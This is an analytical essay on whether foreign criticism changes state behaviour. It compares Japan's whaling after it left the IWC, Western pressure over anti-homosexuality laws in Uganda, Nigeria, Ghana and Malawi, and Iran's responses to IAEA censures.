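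On 26 December 2018 Japan announced that it would leave the International Whaling Commission. The withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019, and commercial hunting began the next day. Japan stopped killing whales in the Antarctic and hunted only in its own territorial sea and exclusive economic zone. Australia had gone to court to stop the Antarctic hunt, but its government's joint ministerial statement, *Japan to exit from International Whaling Commission and cease Southern Ocean whaling* (2018), still called the decision to leave extremely disappointing.

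At first the whalers hunted minke, Bryde's and sei whales. Japan added fin whales, which are much larger, in July 2024. At the end of that year it raised the limit for sei whales from 25 to 56 and lowered the limit for Bryde's whales from 187 to 154, according to the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Japan's continued cooperation with the IWC after its withdrawal from the ICRW*. The agency's *Initial allocations of TAC for 2026* allows 145 minke, 153 Bryde's, 56 sei and 58 fin whales this year, 412 in all. The fleets don't always fill their quotas. Japan Today's *Japan lands 1st catch of year as whaling season begins off Hokkaido* reports that they caught 88 minke whales in 2025 against a quota of 144.

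The Commission still hasn't lifted the moratorium. At its latest meeting, in Hobart from 27 September to 2 October 2026, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling, but Grenada withdrew it on the last day (Alberts, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, 2026). A proposal for a South Atlantic whale sanctuary also failed again. One of the Japanese industry's fiercest opponents had been "delighted" by Japan's exit in 2018 because it expected the Commission to pass the sanctuary once Japan had gone, according to Global Voices' *Conservation groups claim victory as Japan leaves IWC and ends Antarctic whaling* (2019).

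### Did Japan's conduct get worse?

The number of whales killed fell after the exit.

| Year | North Pacific | Antarctic | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1986, commercial | 828 | 1,941 | 2,769 |
| 1988, research | 0 | 241 | 241 |
| 2005, research | 375 | 863 | 1,238 |
| 2018, research | 304 | 333 | 637 |
| 2020, commercial | 307 | 0 | 307 |
| 2025, commercial | 326 | 0 | 326 |

Japan's research plans from before its exit make it possible to estimate how many whales it would have killed had it stayed, a comparison that is rarely available. The published plans called for 333 whales a year in the Antarctic until 2026/27 and 304 a year in the North Pacific until 2028, and in 2018 Japan caught exactly those numbers. If it had stayed and kept to its plans, it would have killed about 3,800 whales from 2020 to 2025, compared with the approximately 1,800 it actually killed.

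The plans also suggest that Japan did not simply move its hunting closer to home. Its North Pacific catch rose from an average of 226 whales a year from 2015 to 2018 to 304 a year from 2020 to 2025, but Japan had planned the higher number before it left the commission. Ending the Antarctic hunt therefore led to a net reduction in the number of whales killed.

The number of whales killed is a poor guide to the weight of the catch, because the Fisheries Agency lists fin whales at 80 tonnes each and minke whales at 5 to 8. Using the middle of the agency's range for each species, the 2018 catch had a live weight of about 7,300 tonnes, the 2023 catch 4,200 and the 2025 catch 8,600. The fin whale figure is probably too high for the animals that Japan catches, but at 50 tonnes each the 2025 total would still be 6,800. Someone who objects to the killing of individual whales should be fairly pleased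 with the outcome, but the industry has regained most of the meat it lost.

Japan also cooperates with the Commission more than its exit suggests. Although the Commission's members no longer have a vote on its catch limits, Japan calculates them by a method that the Commission's scientists developed, tells those scientists in advance about changes, and reports its catches to them. The fin whale limit of 60 in 2025 was about 0.3 percent of the estimated stock.

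Critics wanted Japan to accept that nobody should hunt whales for profit, and Japan now openly does so under its own law. Leaving the commission was therefore a clear act of defiance. With its exit, Japan's conduct worsened on the rule against commercial whaling, but it killed fewer whales. Neither change shows by itself that criticism was the cause.

### Why refusal was popular when so few people eat whale

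Whale meat was once a staple in Japan. According to the Fisheries Agency, consumption peaked at 233,000 tonnes in 1962 and had fallen to 32,000 tonnes by 1985, before the moratorium took effect. In 2023 it was 3,000 tonnes, or about 25 grams a person.

A 2019 poll cited by Kolmaš found that 53 percent of Japanese people considered the withdrawal "very good" or "rather good", while 37 percent were against it. The poll can't show whether foreign criticism had made people fonder of whaling, because it is a single poll, it asked about leaving the Commission, and it was taken around the time of the decision, which the government was defending in public. Kolmaš thinks support tended to grow after the more aggressive foreign campaigns, but he gives no figures.

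The lack of interest in eating whale probably made defiance easier, because leaders faced hardly any domestic pressure to reform. People who never eat whale lose nothing when whaling continues, and few of them pay attention to it. Even Japanese campaigners ask for less than foreign ones do. WWF Japan is relatively supportive of commercial whaling if it is sustainable, and the Dolphin and Whale Action Network opposes commercial whaling but accepts small local hunts in traditional whaling areas. A foreign critic who demands a complete end to whaling therefore has few allies in Japan.

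The supporters of whaling are few but well placed. Kolmaš names politicians of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party from whaling prefectures, the Institute of Cetacean Research, which runs the scientific programmes, and the Japanese Whaling Association. Whaling employed only about 1,000 people, so jobs alone can't explain the supporters' influence. Officials were also concerned about other fisheries. The Fisheries Agency warns that if the logic of protecting whales spreads, fishing for other stocks could be threatened too, including tuna, which Japan eats in large quantities. Giving way on whales might leave officials in a weaker position to defend tuna fishing.

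The same officials spend public money to keep up demand for whale meat. Japan's agriculture ministry requests 5,072 million yen for the 2027 fiscal year, about 40 yen for each person in Japan, in *捕鯨対策*, its budget sheet on support for whaling. The money would pay for surveys that don't kill whales, cooperation with friendly states, and the promotion of whale as food, including lessons in schools. Taxpayers would hardly notice the saving if the government ended this support, which is another reason no party gains much by proposing to end it.

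Politicians could also present the dispute as an attack on the nation. Kolmaš notes that Japan had no large modern whaling industry until the twentieth century, and that the argument from culture became prominent only in the late 1980s, after the pressure had begun. Prime Minister Abe Shinzo and others in his party later described the dispute as a struggle against Western cultural imperialists. A remark in the title of Burgess (2016), *Killing the Practice of Whale Hunting*, equates ending the hunt with killing the Japanese people. Burgess argues that foreign pressure (*gaiatsu*) has failed because the norm against whaling resonates so poorly in Japan.

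Foreign campaigners gave whaling's defenders in Japan useful material. Sea Shepherd ran 11 campaigns against the whaling fleet between 2002 and 2017, in which its crews sprayed whalers with water jets, attacked them with butyric acid and fired signal rockets. Japanese news reports could show foreigners attacking Japanese sailors on the high seas, which even viewers with no opinion about whales could easily object to. Reporters who rely on official press clubs also tended to follow the government's view.

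Japan's rivals also criticize its whaling. *Japan's marine conservation claims undermined by continued whaling* (People's Daily Online, July 2026), published shortly after an ocean summit in Tokyo, accused Japan of contradicting its own environmental promises. Yet Japan's Fisheries Agency, judging by past votes, counts China among the 38 Commission members that support the sustainable use of whales. A Japanese reader would have good reason to doubt that whales were the newspaper's main concern.

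### Trade threats and moral criticism

The biggest drop in Japanese whaling came when the United States threatened something Japan valued more than whales. Moral criticism was louder in the following decades but seems to have put less at risk for Japan. This fits the earlier evidence that criticism works better when the critic can withhold something.

Kolmaš instead separates "soft" shaming, such as diplomatic notes and criticism inside institutions, from "hard" shaming, such as attacks on ships and protests in whaling towns. He argues that soft shaming, which was common before the moratorium, had a fairly strong influence on Japan's policy because it suited a political culture in which the state passes norms down to society, while hard shaming had no effect or did damage. This is doubtful as an account of policy, though it may be true of public opinion. The years of soft shaming were also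 the years of the American fishing threat, and by his own account Japan accepted the moratorium because of that threat, so we don't know what soft shaming would have achieved alone.

The threat had limits too. It got Japan to withdraw its objection without convincing anyone that whaling was wrong, and within months Japan had found a legal way to continue on a smaller scale. It also depended on Japan wanting access to American waters and on Washington being willing to use the threat. CounterPunch's *Countering Japan's Defiance of International Whaling Conventions* (2025), an opinion piece, argues that Japan later had leverage of its own, because other governments wanted its help on climate change and the United States needed it as a partner against China, and both goals mattered more than whaling.

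Giving way in 1986 also left Japan without its objection, so it could later hunt commercially only by breaking the convention or leaving it. A member that had kept its objection could have hunted commercially within the rules and without leaving.

### Money, demand and deadlock

Japan also had reasons to leave that had little to do with resentment of foreigners. Antarctic whaling was expensive, and experts quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *Japan to resume commercial whaling after pulling out of IWC* said that leaving let Japan save that money while looking tough to conservatives who regard whaling as a matter of national pride. The Iruka & Kujira Action Network (2018), the Japanese campaign group mentioned above under its English name, also held that the government's real reasons for ending research whaling included its cost, not just the Commission's faults.

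This explains the end of the Antarctic hunt better than it explains the exit, since Japan could have stopped sailing south and remained a member. The state also still pays for whaling. Its 2025 whaling budget was roughly 15 million yen for each whale caught that year, though much of the money goes on surveys.

Falling demand also suggests that the government may have used a defiant announcement to cover a retreat. So little whale meat was being sold that a smaller hunt near home was enough. Legal Planet's *Japan Quitting the International Whaling Commission* (2018) describes young Japanese as tired of the dispute. Komatsu's *Hard Truths About Commercial Whaling in Japan* (2019) suggests that leaving the convention, though widely portrayed as a victory for the whalers, may finish off the industry.

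Some supporters of whaling wanted Japan to defy its critics more than it did. The Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research's *Japan Ties Its Own Hands in Withdrawing from the IWC* (2019) argues that Japan should have stayed in the convention, started commercial whaling in its own waters, and continued its research hunts in the Southern Ocean and the Northwest Pacific. By leaving, Japan lost the use of the convention's research clause, which had given its Antarctic hunt legal cover.

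The Japanese government says it left because the Commission was deadlocked, and there is a strong case for this explanation. Japan's requests for quotas failed 21 times, and its opponents' proposal for a South Atlantic sanctuary failed 10 times between 2001 and the exit. After the 2014 vote, Japan sent its opponents a questionnaire asking for their scientific and legal reasons. According to the Fisheries Agency, they replied only that they supported the moratorium. *Exit Japan Exit International Whaling Commission* (2024) describes a paradox: the Commission was weak when whaling was a large industry, but hundreds of people attend its meetings now that the industry has almost vanished.

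In 1997 the Commission's Irish chairman proposed a compromise that would have phased out research catches in the Antarctic and allowed whaling within states' own zones. The talks collapsed, and Japan blames Australia, Britain and others for refusing to continue. Japan's own policy change in 2019 closely resembled that proposal. Many critics were understandably unwilling to accept any commercial whaling, but if they had accepted some, they could probably have had the same result two decades earlier, with Japan still inside the Commission.

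The effects of deadlock and criticism on Japan's decision to leave are hard to separate, because the states that outvoted Japan also denounced it. But the votes would have blocked Japan even without the criticism. Kolmaš treats Japan's inability to win a majority as a key reason for the exit, along with Abe's wish to present Japan as a strong and sovereign country. In his view, shaming made the decision easier by creating a public mood in favour of leaving. That modest role is plausible and consistent with the poll.

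### Norway and Iceland

Norway also objected to the moratorium and never withdrew its objection. Statista's *Whaling no end in sight* recounts that Norway too reduced its hunt when the United States threatened its seafood exports. Its catch fell from 373 minke whales in 1987 to 29 in 1988. Norway resumed commercial whaling under its objection in 1993 and was killing over 600 whales a year by 1998. It killed more whales than Japan did in every year from 2019 to 2023. WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026) gives Norway's current quota as 1,400, though its whalers usually take far fewer, and says that only 1 to 2 percent of Norwegians eat whale regularly.

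Norway generally attracts less criticism than Japan, perhaps because its whalers stay out of the Antarctic. Yet it has hunted more whales, which suggests that foreign criticism is not the main reason rich countries keep whaling, and that a small industry with supporters in government is enough to sustain it. Norway's legal position also mattered, because it could hunt for profit while remaining in the International Whaling Commission and so had no reason to leave.

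Iceland hunted under research permits until 1989 and left the Commission in 1992. The Commission's records show no Icelandic catch while it was outside. Iceland rejoined in 2002 after two failed attempts, with a reservation exempting it from the moratorium, and resumed commercial hunting in 2006. Legal Planet regards this as a precedent for Japan's return. By the time of WAMC's report, Icelandic whalers had killed 80 fin whales in 2026, mostly for tourists to eat, and the government was considering a permanent ban.

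## Western criticism, aid conditions and laws against homosexuality

When African governments defy Western critics over homosexuality, gay and transgender citizens face prison and, in Uganda, a possible death sentence, whereas Japan's defiance over whaling did little harm to people. Politicians in Uganda and Nigeria had drafted their laws before Western governments criticised them, and the criticism then made the laws more rewarding to defend. The timing therefore supports a narrower claim than the one scholars often make, that these laws are a backlash. Pressure that put money at risk sometimes delayed or softened the laws.

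### Uganda, step by step

Uganda's penal code, which dates from British rule, already punished sex between men with life imprisonment. The table shows how later steps relate to foreign pressure.

| Date | What happened | Relation to foreign pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2009 | David Bahati, a member of parliament, introduces a bill with the death penalty for some offences | Before Western governments criticised it |
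| Late 2009 to May 2011 | Western leaders condemn the bill, and it lapses when parliament's term ends | During the first wave of criticism |
| December 2013 | Parliament passes a revived bill with life imprisonment instead of death | After four years of criticism and threats |
| February 2014 | President Museveni signs it | After an American warning, before donors cut aid over it |
| February to June 2014 | Donors suspend or redirect aid, and Washington bans some officials from travelling there | A response to the act |
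| August 2014 | The Constitutional Court annuls the act | After the aid cuts |
| May 2023 | Museveni signs a new act that includes the death penalty | After renewed criticism |
| August 2023 | The World Bank suspends new funding | A response to the new act |
| April 2024 | The Constitutional Court upholds most of the act and strikes out parts of it | During the suspension |
| Mid-2025 | The World Bank resumes funding | The act remains in force |

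Donors cut aid to Uganda over each law only after Museveni had signed it, so the cuts can't have caused that law. The 2014 cuts might have contributed to the 2023 act, but it came nine years later. If foreign pressure helped to pass the first law, it did so through condemnation and threats.

The best evidence that Western criticism helped Uganda's anti-homosexuality bill comes from a meeting of parliamentarians in Quebec in October 2012. Canada's foreign minister, John Baird, criticised Uganda's treatment of gay people, and Rebecca Kadaga, the speaker of Uganda's parliament, replied that Uganda was not a Canadian colony. Supporters welcomed her at the airport when she got home, and within weeks she promised to pass the bill as a Christmas present to Ugandans. Baird's criticism increased what Kadaga, who could move the bill forward, stood to gain politically from supporting it, but parliament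 took another year to pass it.

Uganda also made concessions in these years. In January 2010 Museveni told his party that the bill had become a foreign policy matter and needed careful handling. The version that parliament passed in 2013 no longer included the death penalty. The court annulled the act on 1 August 2014, three days before African leaders, including Museveni, gathered for a summit in Washington. The timing resembles China's release of detainees around meetings with American officials. But the judges said they annulled the act because too few members had been present for the vote. Museveni had made the same complaint before he signed, so the court had a good legal reason to act without any pressure from abroad.

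The 2023 act reversed the concession on the death penalty by imposing it for "aggravated homosexuality". According to Reuters' *Case against Ugandan man charged with “aggravated homosexuality” dropped, lawyer says* (2026), this includes repeat offences and sex with a minor, an elderly person or a person with disabilities.

In 2024 the court struck down parts of this second act, including the duty to report suspected homosexual acts to the police. Some people suspected that the judges feared losing donors. TimesLIVE's *Anti-LGBTQ laws in Ghana and Uganda feel the heat from sanctions* (2024) reports that a judiciary spokesperson replied that the ruling rested on law and "objective principles of state policy". It also reports that Museveni's critics think judicial independence has eroded badly during his rule. If they are right, the ruling may reflect what he wanted, and he had reason to want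 the World Bank back.

### Nigeria and Britain's aid threat

Nigeria's government proposed a law against same-sex marriage in January 2006, weeks after South Africa's highest court ruled in favour of such marriages, but the proposal failed. A new bill was already before the Senate on 30 October 2011, when Britain's prime minister, David Cameron, said that countries receiving British aid should respect gay rights and could lose money if they did not.

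The Senate passed the bill 30 days later. Its president, David Mark, said any country that wanted to withhold aid over the bill was free to do so. The lower house did not pass it until May 2013, and President Goodluck Jonathan signed it in January 2014. The law punishes a same-sex marriage or civil union with 14 years in prison, and running or joining a gay organisation with up to 10 years.

Cameron's threat clearly affected what Mark said. It may also have hurried the Senate or enlarged its majority, but the senators had taken up the bill before he spoke and might well have passed it that autumn anyway. Anger at Britain is a poor explanation for why Jonathan signed the bill 26 months later. He faced an election in early 2015, and surveys in 2013 found that more than nine in ten Nigerians thought society should not accept homosexuality.

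The threat was also weak. It covered only general budget support, money that a donor pays directly into a government's budget, and Nigeria's government got most of its revenue from oil. In terms of the leader's choice described earlier, Cameron considerably increased the penalty for seeming to give in but added almost nothing to the outside penalty for refusing.

### Where the laws stand in late 2026

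Uganda still enforces its 2023 act, but unevenly. On 2 February 2026 a court dropped the case against the first man charged with aggravated homosexuality. He had spent nearly a year in custody, and the magistrate found him to be of unsound mind. The court had already moved the case from the act to the older penal code, which removed the risk of a death sentence. His lawyer, Douglas Mawadri, told the German newspaper taz (*„Antihomosexualitätsgesetz“ in Uganda*) that this change was a political step after worldwide criticism of the death penalty. Mawadri can't know the court's motives, but his explanation is plausible.

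Mawadri said police made further arrests under the act the next day, and his organisation was paying for lawyers in nearly a hundred cases. On 18 February, officers in the city of Arua arrested two women whose neighbours had reported them for kissing. GCN's *Police in Uganda detain two women accused of kissing under anti-LGBTQ+ law* (2026) quotes the activist Frank Mugisha, who said criminals were using the law to blackmail gay people because victims were too frightened to go to the police. Prosecutors withdrew the charges against the women in July. *Ugandan authorities drop case against two women accused of kissing in public* (La Jiwe, 2026) calls this a rare victory. Freedom House rates Uganda "Not Free" partly because of its anti-gay laws, according to *Uganda's 'Not Free' rating partly due to anti-LGBT laws* (La Jiwe, 2026).

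Ghana's parliament has twice passed a bill against homosexuality, but it has not become law. The first version, passed in February 2024, lapsed because President Nana Akufo-Addo left office in January 2025 without signing it. Parliament passed a new version on 29 May 2026. It keeps the existing maximum of three years in prison for same-sex acts, introduces a sentence of three to five years for funding or promoting them, and requires people to report them, according to The Citizen's *Ghana lawmakers approve bill criminalizing LGBTQ 'promotion', official says* (2026).

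Within days, the speaker, Alban Bagbin, told members to reconsider the bill because the vote had not followed the house's rules (allAfrica, *Ghana*, 2026). The bill also contained mistakes, for instance in how it calculated fines, and in early November it still had not reached President John Mahama. The majority leader, James Agalga, promised to get a corrected version to him that month, after a fresh vote, and said that little of substance would change (De Barros, *Ghana’s Anti-LGBTQ+ Bill*, 2026). Bagbin, who strongly supports the bill, had threatened to name any members who held it up. So there is no good sign that foreign criticism is causing this second delay, although a president worried about donors might find the delay convenient.

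Other West African states have moved faster. Mali's military government criminalized homosexual acts in a new penal code in late 2024. Burkina Faso's lawmakers voted for their country's first such ban in September 2025. Senegal's president signed a law in March 2026 that doubled the maximum sentence to ten years and made it a crime to promote homosexuality. According to a headline on Africanews' *Ghana approves sweeping anti-LGBTQ law* (2026), Senegal's prime minister accused a "tyrannical West" of wanting to "impose" homosexuality.

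### The case for a backlash

Kadaga's welcome at the airport supports Terman's view that Western condemnation turned the Ugandan bill into a symbol of sovereignty. In her dissertation, Terman also argues that governments often provoke shaming on purpose because they expect to gain from resisting it. She adds that a nation can come to treat rejecting the foreign norm as part of its identity. That would help explain why Ugandan politicians returned to the subject in 2023 after losing in court.

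Dreier (2018), in *Resisting Rights to Renounce Imperialism*, studied East African churches that resisted the inclusion of gay people. She argues that religious leaders there not only reject norms that clash with local beliefs but also use the clash to win standing at home as opponents of imperialism. Global rights campaigns therefore unintentionally give them a reason to resist in public. This mechanism differs somewhat from Terman's because it can operate even if no foreign government has criticized Uganda.

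Fernando Nuñez-Mietz and Lucrecia García Iommi use the term "norm immunization" for cases where opponents see a norm spreading through foreign campaigns and pass laws against it before it can win support at home. For example, Uganda's parliament added a ban on same-sex marriage to the constitution in 2005, when hardly any Ugandans were asking for such marriages. Nigeria banned them in 2014, although no official would have registered one anyway. *The transnational politics of Uganda's anti-homosexuality bill* quotes the preamble to Bahati's 2009 bill, whose stated aim was to protect Ugandan families from "sexual rights activists seeking to impose their values".

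Ghana's bill has a similar origin. In January 2021 a gay rights group opened a centre in Accra, and Western diplomats attended the opening. Police raided the centre within weeks, and members of parliament introduced the first version of the bill later that year.

The idea explains better than ordinary accounts of social conservatism why a parliament would ban something nobody is doing. But it mostly describes a reaction to the promotion of gay rights rather than to criticism of a government. South Africa's judges were not criticising Nigeria when they ruled on marriage. If a Western government stopped criticising Uganda, the supposed threat would remain, because Ugandans would still hear about same-sex weddings abroad. It is also hard to tell whether politicians' fear of foreign influence is sincere, since they gain from announcing the threat either way.

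In *Transnational Backlash and the Deinstitutionalization of Liberal Norms* (2023), the sociologist Kristopher Velasco argues that integration into international life can make countries less liberal, as well as more liberal as researchers usually expect, because opponents of gay rights also organise across borders, through channels that liberal states built. He collected original data on countries over time and used several statistical models, including one that can help show which of two changes came first. He found that countries more exposed to global norms expanded or restricted gay rights depending on their position in the international networks for and against those rights.

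This is the best cross-national evidence of a backlash on this subject, but it also supports the other side of the argument. Velasco measures exposure to global norms, so a country can score high without any government having condemned it. And if exposure leads to harsher laws mainly where organised opponents are present, those opponents deserve much of the blame.

### What else was pushing the laws

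American opponents of homosexuality were organising in Uganda before Western criticism of Bahati's bill began. In March 2009, seven months before he introduced it, American evangelicals led a conference in Kampala on the supposed dangers of homosexuality. Some scholars think American conservatives were losing this fight at home and moved it to a country where they could win. On this view, American activists played a large role in the law, but as its sponsors rather than its critics. This also casts doubt on the claim that the law defended Uganda from Western interference.

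This account can understate the part Ugandans themselves played. Churches in Uganda, Nigeria and Ghana have large congregations and their own reasons for opposing homosexuality, so a politician who wanted their support had a motive for these laws with or without foreign allies. In Ghana, religious leaders urged members of the governing party to vote on the new bill and have pressed Mahama since he took office, as MyJoyOnline's *Ghana's anti-LGBTQ+ bill forces high-stakes reckoning over national sovereignty and foreign aid* describes.

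Ghana's parties also compete over who is tougher on homosexuality. *Sam George Rejects Minority Push for 3 to 5-Year Jail Terms* reports that, during a second consideration of the bill, the opposition proposed raising the sentence for same-sex acts to between three and five years. Sam George, a sponsor of the bill, refused, saying its real purpose was to punish promoters. Alexander Afenyo-Markin, the opposition leader, then accused the governing party of using the bill to win the election and changing its position afterwards. Afenyo-Markin is not a neutral witness, but his accusation makes sense only if politicians think the bill wins votes. He also directed it at the other party, not at Western critics.

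The recent spread of these laws is also a problem for the view that criticism drives them. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States largely stopped promoting gay rights abroad. Burkina Faso, Senegal and Ghana all acted after that. European governments and the UN still object, but if American condemnation had been the main cause, one would expect fewer new laws once it stopped. A defender of the backlash theory can reply that years of condemnation had already made the subject a matter of sovereignty. That could be true, but a theory that predicts harsher laws both during and after the pressure is very hard to test.

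### Malawi's pardon

In May 2010 a Malawian court sentenced Steven Monjeza and Tiwonge Chimbalanga to 14 years in prison with hard labour after they held an engagement ceremony. Donors and human rights groups condemned the sentence. Nine days after the sentencing, President Bingu wa Mutharika pardoned them during a visit by the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon. Mutharika said they had offended against Malawi's culture, religion and laws, but that he was releasing them on humanitarian grounds.

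Given what Mutharika said about the prisoners, his decision to pardon them after nine days is hard to explain without the foreign pressure. Malawi depended on donors for a large part of its budget, so refusing would have been expensive. The speech also let him comply without conceding anything about homosexuality, which limited the damage from seeming to give in.

The request was also small, since Mutharika only had to free two people and could leave the law alone. He pardoned them, but in January 2011 he signed an amendment that made sex between women a crime as well. His justice minister defended it as treating men and women equally, and there is no evidence that resentment over the pardon motivated it. Any account of Malawi as a success should include both the prisoners' release and the harsher law that followed within a year.

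Uganda's recent cases look similar. Courts and prosecutors have dropped individual charges while parliament has kept the act. As with the Chinese prisoners, a government can give way over one detainee much more easily than over a policy it has defended in public.

### Condemnation and money

Aid conditions and criticism usually come together, and people who argue about "Western pressure" often mean both, but they should have different effects. Public condemnation mostly raises the penalty a government faces for seeming to give in. A threat to withhold aid makes refusing more costly, but if the donor makes the threat in a speech, it also raises the penalty for seeming to give in. Dasandi and Erez observe that donors may feel they have little choice, because people expect them to respond to abuses this way.

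| Case | How public the pressure was | Money at risk | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malawi, 2010 | Public criticism and a visit by the UN Secretary-General | A large part of the budget | The president pardoned both prisoners |
| Nigeria, 2011 | A threat by Britain's prime minister | Little, compared with oil revenue | The Senate passed the bill a month later |
| Uganda, 2014 | Loud American condemnation and threats | Substantial aid | The president signed, and a court annulled the act five months later |
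| Ghana, 2024 | Public criticism and a warning from Ghana's own finance ministry | About $3.8 billion from the World Bank | The president never signed |

Leaders conceded most where a lot of money was at stake and nobody had to deliver a public ultimatum, though four cases can't establish much and critics asked for different things in each. Ghana is the clearest example. In March 2024 its finance ministry warned that signing the anti-LGBT bill could cost the country about $3.8 billion in World Bank money over five to six years. Coming from a Ghanaian official, that argument didn't have to sound like foreign pressure. Human rights groups thought Akufo-Addo was avoiding a clash with Western donors, according to Benin Web TV's *Ghana* (2026). NewsGhana's *Parliament passes anti-LGBT bill with new exemptions* (2026) instead reports his stated concerns about human rights and the rule of law, and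 opponents were also challenging the bill in court.

That article also says the 2026 version is milder in one respect, because Parliament exempted lawyers, journalists and health workers who deal with gay people in their work. The majority leader at the time said this was to protect legitimate professional work. The exemptions address some of the critics' complaints, but lawyers and journalists in Ghana also had good reason to ask for them.

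According to *Norm contestation in EU foreign policy*, the United States responded to Uganda's 2014 act with public shaming, political dialogue, aid cuts, military sanctions and visa bans, while the European Union issued two statements and otherwise worked behind the scenes with President Museveni. Both were dealing with him in the same months, so nobody can tell which approach had more influence on what followed.

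The World Bank's suspension of funding tested financial pressure more directly. It lasted nearly two years. The Citizen's *Uganda court dismisses first case under harsh anti-gay law* dates the return of funding to mid-2025. By then the Bank had accepted safeguards meant to stop its projects from excluding gay and transgender people, so it had changed how its own money was spent, but Uganda still had the act. Ghana's parliament voted less than a year after the Bank resumed funding to Uganda, when the threat of losing the Bank's money must have looked weaker than it had in 2024.

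### What activists asked for

In October 2011 more than 50 African organisations signed a statement against Britain's threat to cut aid. They argued that other citizens would blame gay people for the lost money, and that gay Africans use the same clinics and schools as everyone else. They asked Britain to pay for programmes run by local communities and to support African human rights institutions. In March 2014 a coalition of Ugandan groups opposed general cuts in aid to Uganda but supported cuts to the government departments directly responsible for persecution.

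Schwenke, an adviser quoted by Devex that year, suggested attaching a condition to $90 million that the World Bank was about to approve for Ugandan health care. The government would have to show that its services included sexual minorities. The Bank postponed the loan, and its safeguards a decade later resembled her proposal. A leader can accept a condition like this more easily than a demand for repeal, because parliament doesn't have to reverse a vote.

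Activists disagreed about whether the pressure was excessive. Context (2024) quotes a Ugandan campaigner, Kabuye, who said that sanctions had not been enough to make Uganda respect gay people's rights. Because parts of the act had survived, he thought sanctions had been only partly effective. Ghana's parliament passed its bill in February 2024 despite the risk of similar sanctions.

### What surveys add

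Survey research in Kenya and other African countries finds that people who trust their own government tend to dislike conditions on aid because they see them as a threat to sovereignty. People who distrust their government see the conditions as a way to hold it to account, provided they trust the donor. A threat to cut aid to Uganda would therefore annoy President Museveni's supporters most, and they are the people he most needs to please.

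*Value Similarity and Norm Change* reports an experiment in Uganda on attitudes to homosexuality. Angola, Botswana, Mozambique and South Africa have all moved towards legal protection of some gay rights, and the researcher tested whether Ugandans would respond better to this news from Africans than from Westerners. They did not. A single message did not improve beliefs or behaviour, and messages from both kinds of source produced a backlash. This is some evidence against the idea that people object mainly to being lectured by former colonial powers, since many Ugandans seem to have objected to the message itself on this subject.

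A similar experiment in Jordan found no backlash when the United States endorsed a policy, regardless of what respondents thought of America. Responses depended to some extent on whether people supported or opposed the Jordanian monarchy. *On Local Backlash to Foreign Human Rights Pressure*, published by Political Violence at Glance, leaves open whether the result holds in Uganda, where Museveni's nationalist rhetoric may have more appeal.

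The most encouraging result comes from Zimbabwe, where Ayoub wrote the messages with local activists. They presented same-sex relationships as part of Africa's own history, disputing the claim that homosexuality is "un-African". None caused a backlash. One that appealed to indigenous tradition reduced prejudice towards gay neighbours, and another that drew on the liberation struggle may have increased support for equal rights. Unlike the Ugandan messages, which reported what other countries were doing no matter who delivered them, the Zimbabwean ones gave people a reason to see tolerance as their own.

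## Escalation after censure in arms control

A government that defies its critics over nuclear technology can frighten its neighbours into arming themselves, a danger that was absent from the disputes over whaling and Uganda's penal code. The main recent case is Iran's dispute with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether states are diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's 35-nation Board of Governors has censured Iran repeatedly since 2020. Iran has often responded within days by showing inspectors less or enriching more uranium. The censures probably caused some of these steps, but the largest steps followed sabotage, killing and bombing.

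### Votes and responses since 2020

Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a state without nuclear weapons. Such states promise not to build any, and each signs a safeguards agreement that lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear material. Iran's enrichment plants raise the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need less than 5 percent, and a weapon needs about 90 percent. In 2015 Iran also accepted limits on enrichment and extra monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief, but the United States abandoned the deal in 2018.

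In June 2022 Britain, France, Germany and the United States asked the Board to censure Iran for failing to explain nuclear material at three undeclared sites. On 8 June, before the vote, American diplomats complained about reports that Iran would cut monitoring in response (Iran International 2022, *US Says Iran Removing IAEA Cameras 'Extremely Regrettable'*). Iran shut down two monitoring devices at its Natanz enrichment plant that day. The Board passed the resolution by 30 votes to 2, with three abstentions (Davenport 2022, *IAEA Board Rebukes Iran*). The next day the Agency's head, Rafael Grossi, announced that Iran was removing 27 cameras (Gambrell 2022, *Iran Pulls U.N. Nuke Cameras in Possible "Fatal Blow" to Deal*).

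The table compares that vote with the resolutions since June 2025.

| What the Board did | What Iran did in the following weeks | What else was happening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 June 2022: censured Iran over the three sites | Removed 27 cameras, having shut down two devices on the day of the vote | Talks on reviving the 2015 deal |
| 12 June 2025: found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement | Declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that month, and suspended cooperation in late June | Israel began bombing on 13 June, and the United States joined in |
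| November 2025: demanded information on Iran's uranium | Did not supply it | Inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites |
| 10 June 2026: repeated the demand | Said it would decide how to respond | The United States and Iran were at war |
| 9 September 2026: reported Iran to the UN Security Council | Members of parliament submitted a bill to leave the NPT, which has not become law | The war continued and talks stalled |

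JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* notes that Iran had answered earlier rebukes by expanding its nuclear work or curbing cooperation. By most accounts, Iran began enriching to 60 percent at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, after an IAEA board resolution in November 2022. After resolutions in June and November 2024, it installed or started up more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. After the November 2025 resolution, it also cancelled an inspection arrangement agreed in Cairo that September.

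Iran responded differently to the June 2020 resolution. It condemned the resolution but agreed in August to let inspectors into the two sites they had asked to see.

### Did the censures cause the steps?

Iran's removal of monitoring cameras in June 2022 is the clearest case of backlash. It came within a day of the censure vote, too soon to be a coincidence. But Iran was probably bargaining rather than reacting in anger, since it had also cut monitoring before the vote, partly as a threat. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* explains that the 27 cameras monitored Iran's commitments under the 2015 deal, which Washington had already left. About 40 other cameras stayed in place, according to Dawn's *Iran's removal of cameras may deal 'fatal blow' to nuclear talks*. Iran had shown that censure would lead to less monitoring, and it could still remove more cameras if it was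 censured again.

If Iran hoped to discourage further votes, it had limited success, although support for the resolutions fell from 30 votes in 2022 to 21 in June 2026 and abstentions rose from three to ten. Fear of retaliation may explain part of this shift, but the Board's membership also changes every year, and some governments may have been reluctant to condemn a country that others had just bombed.

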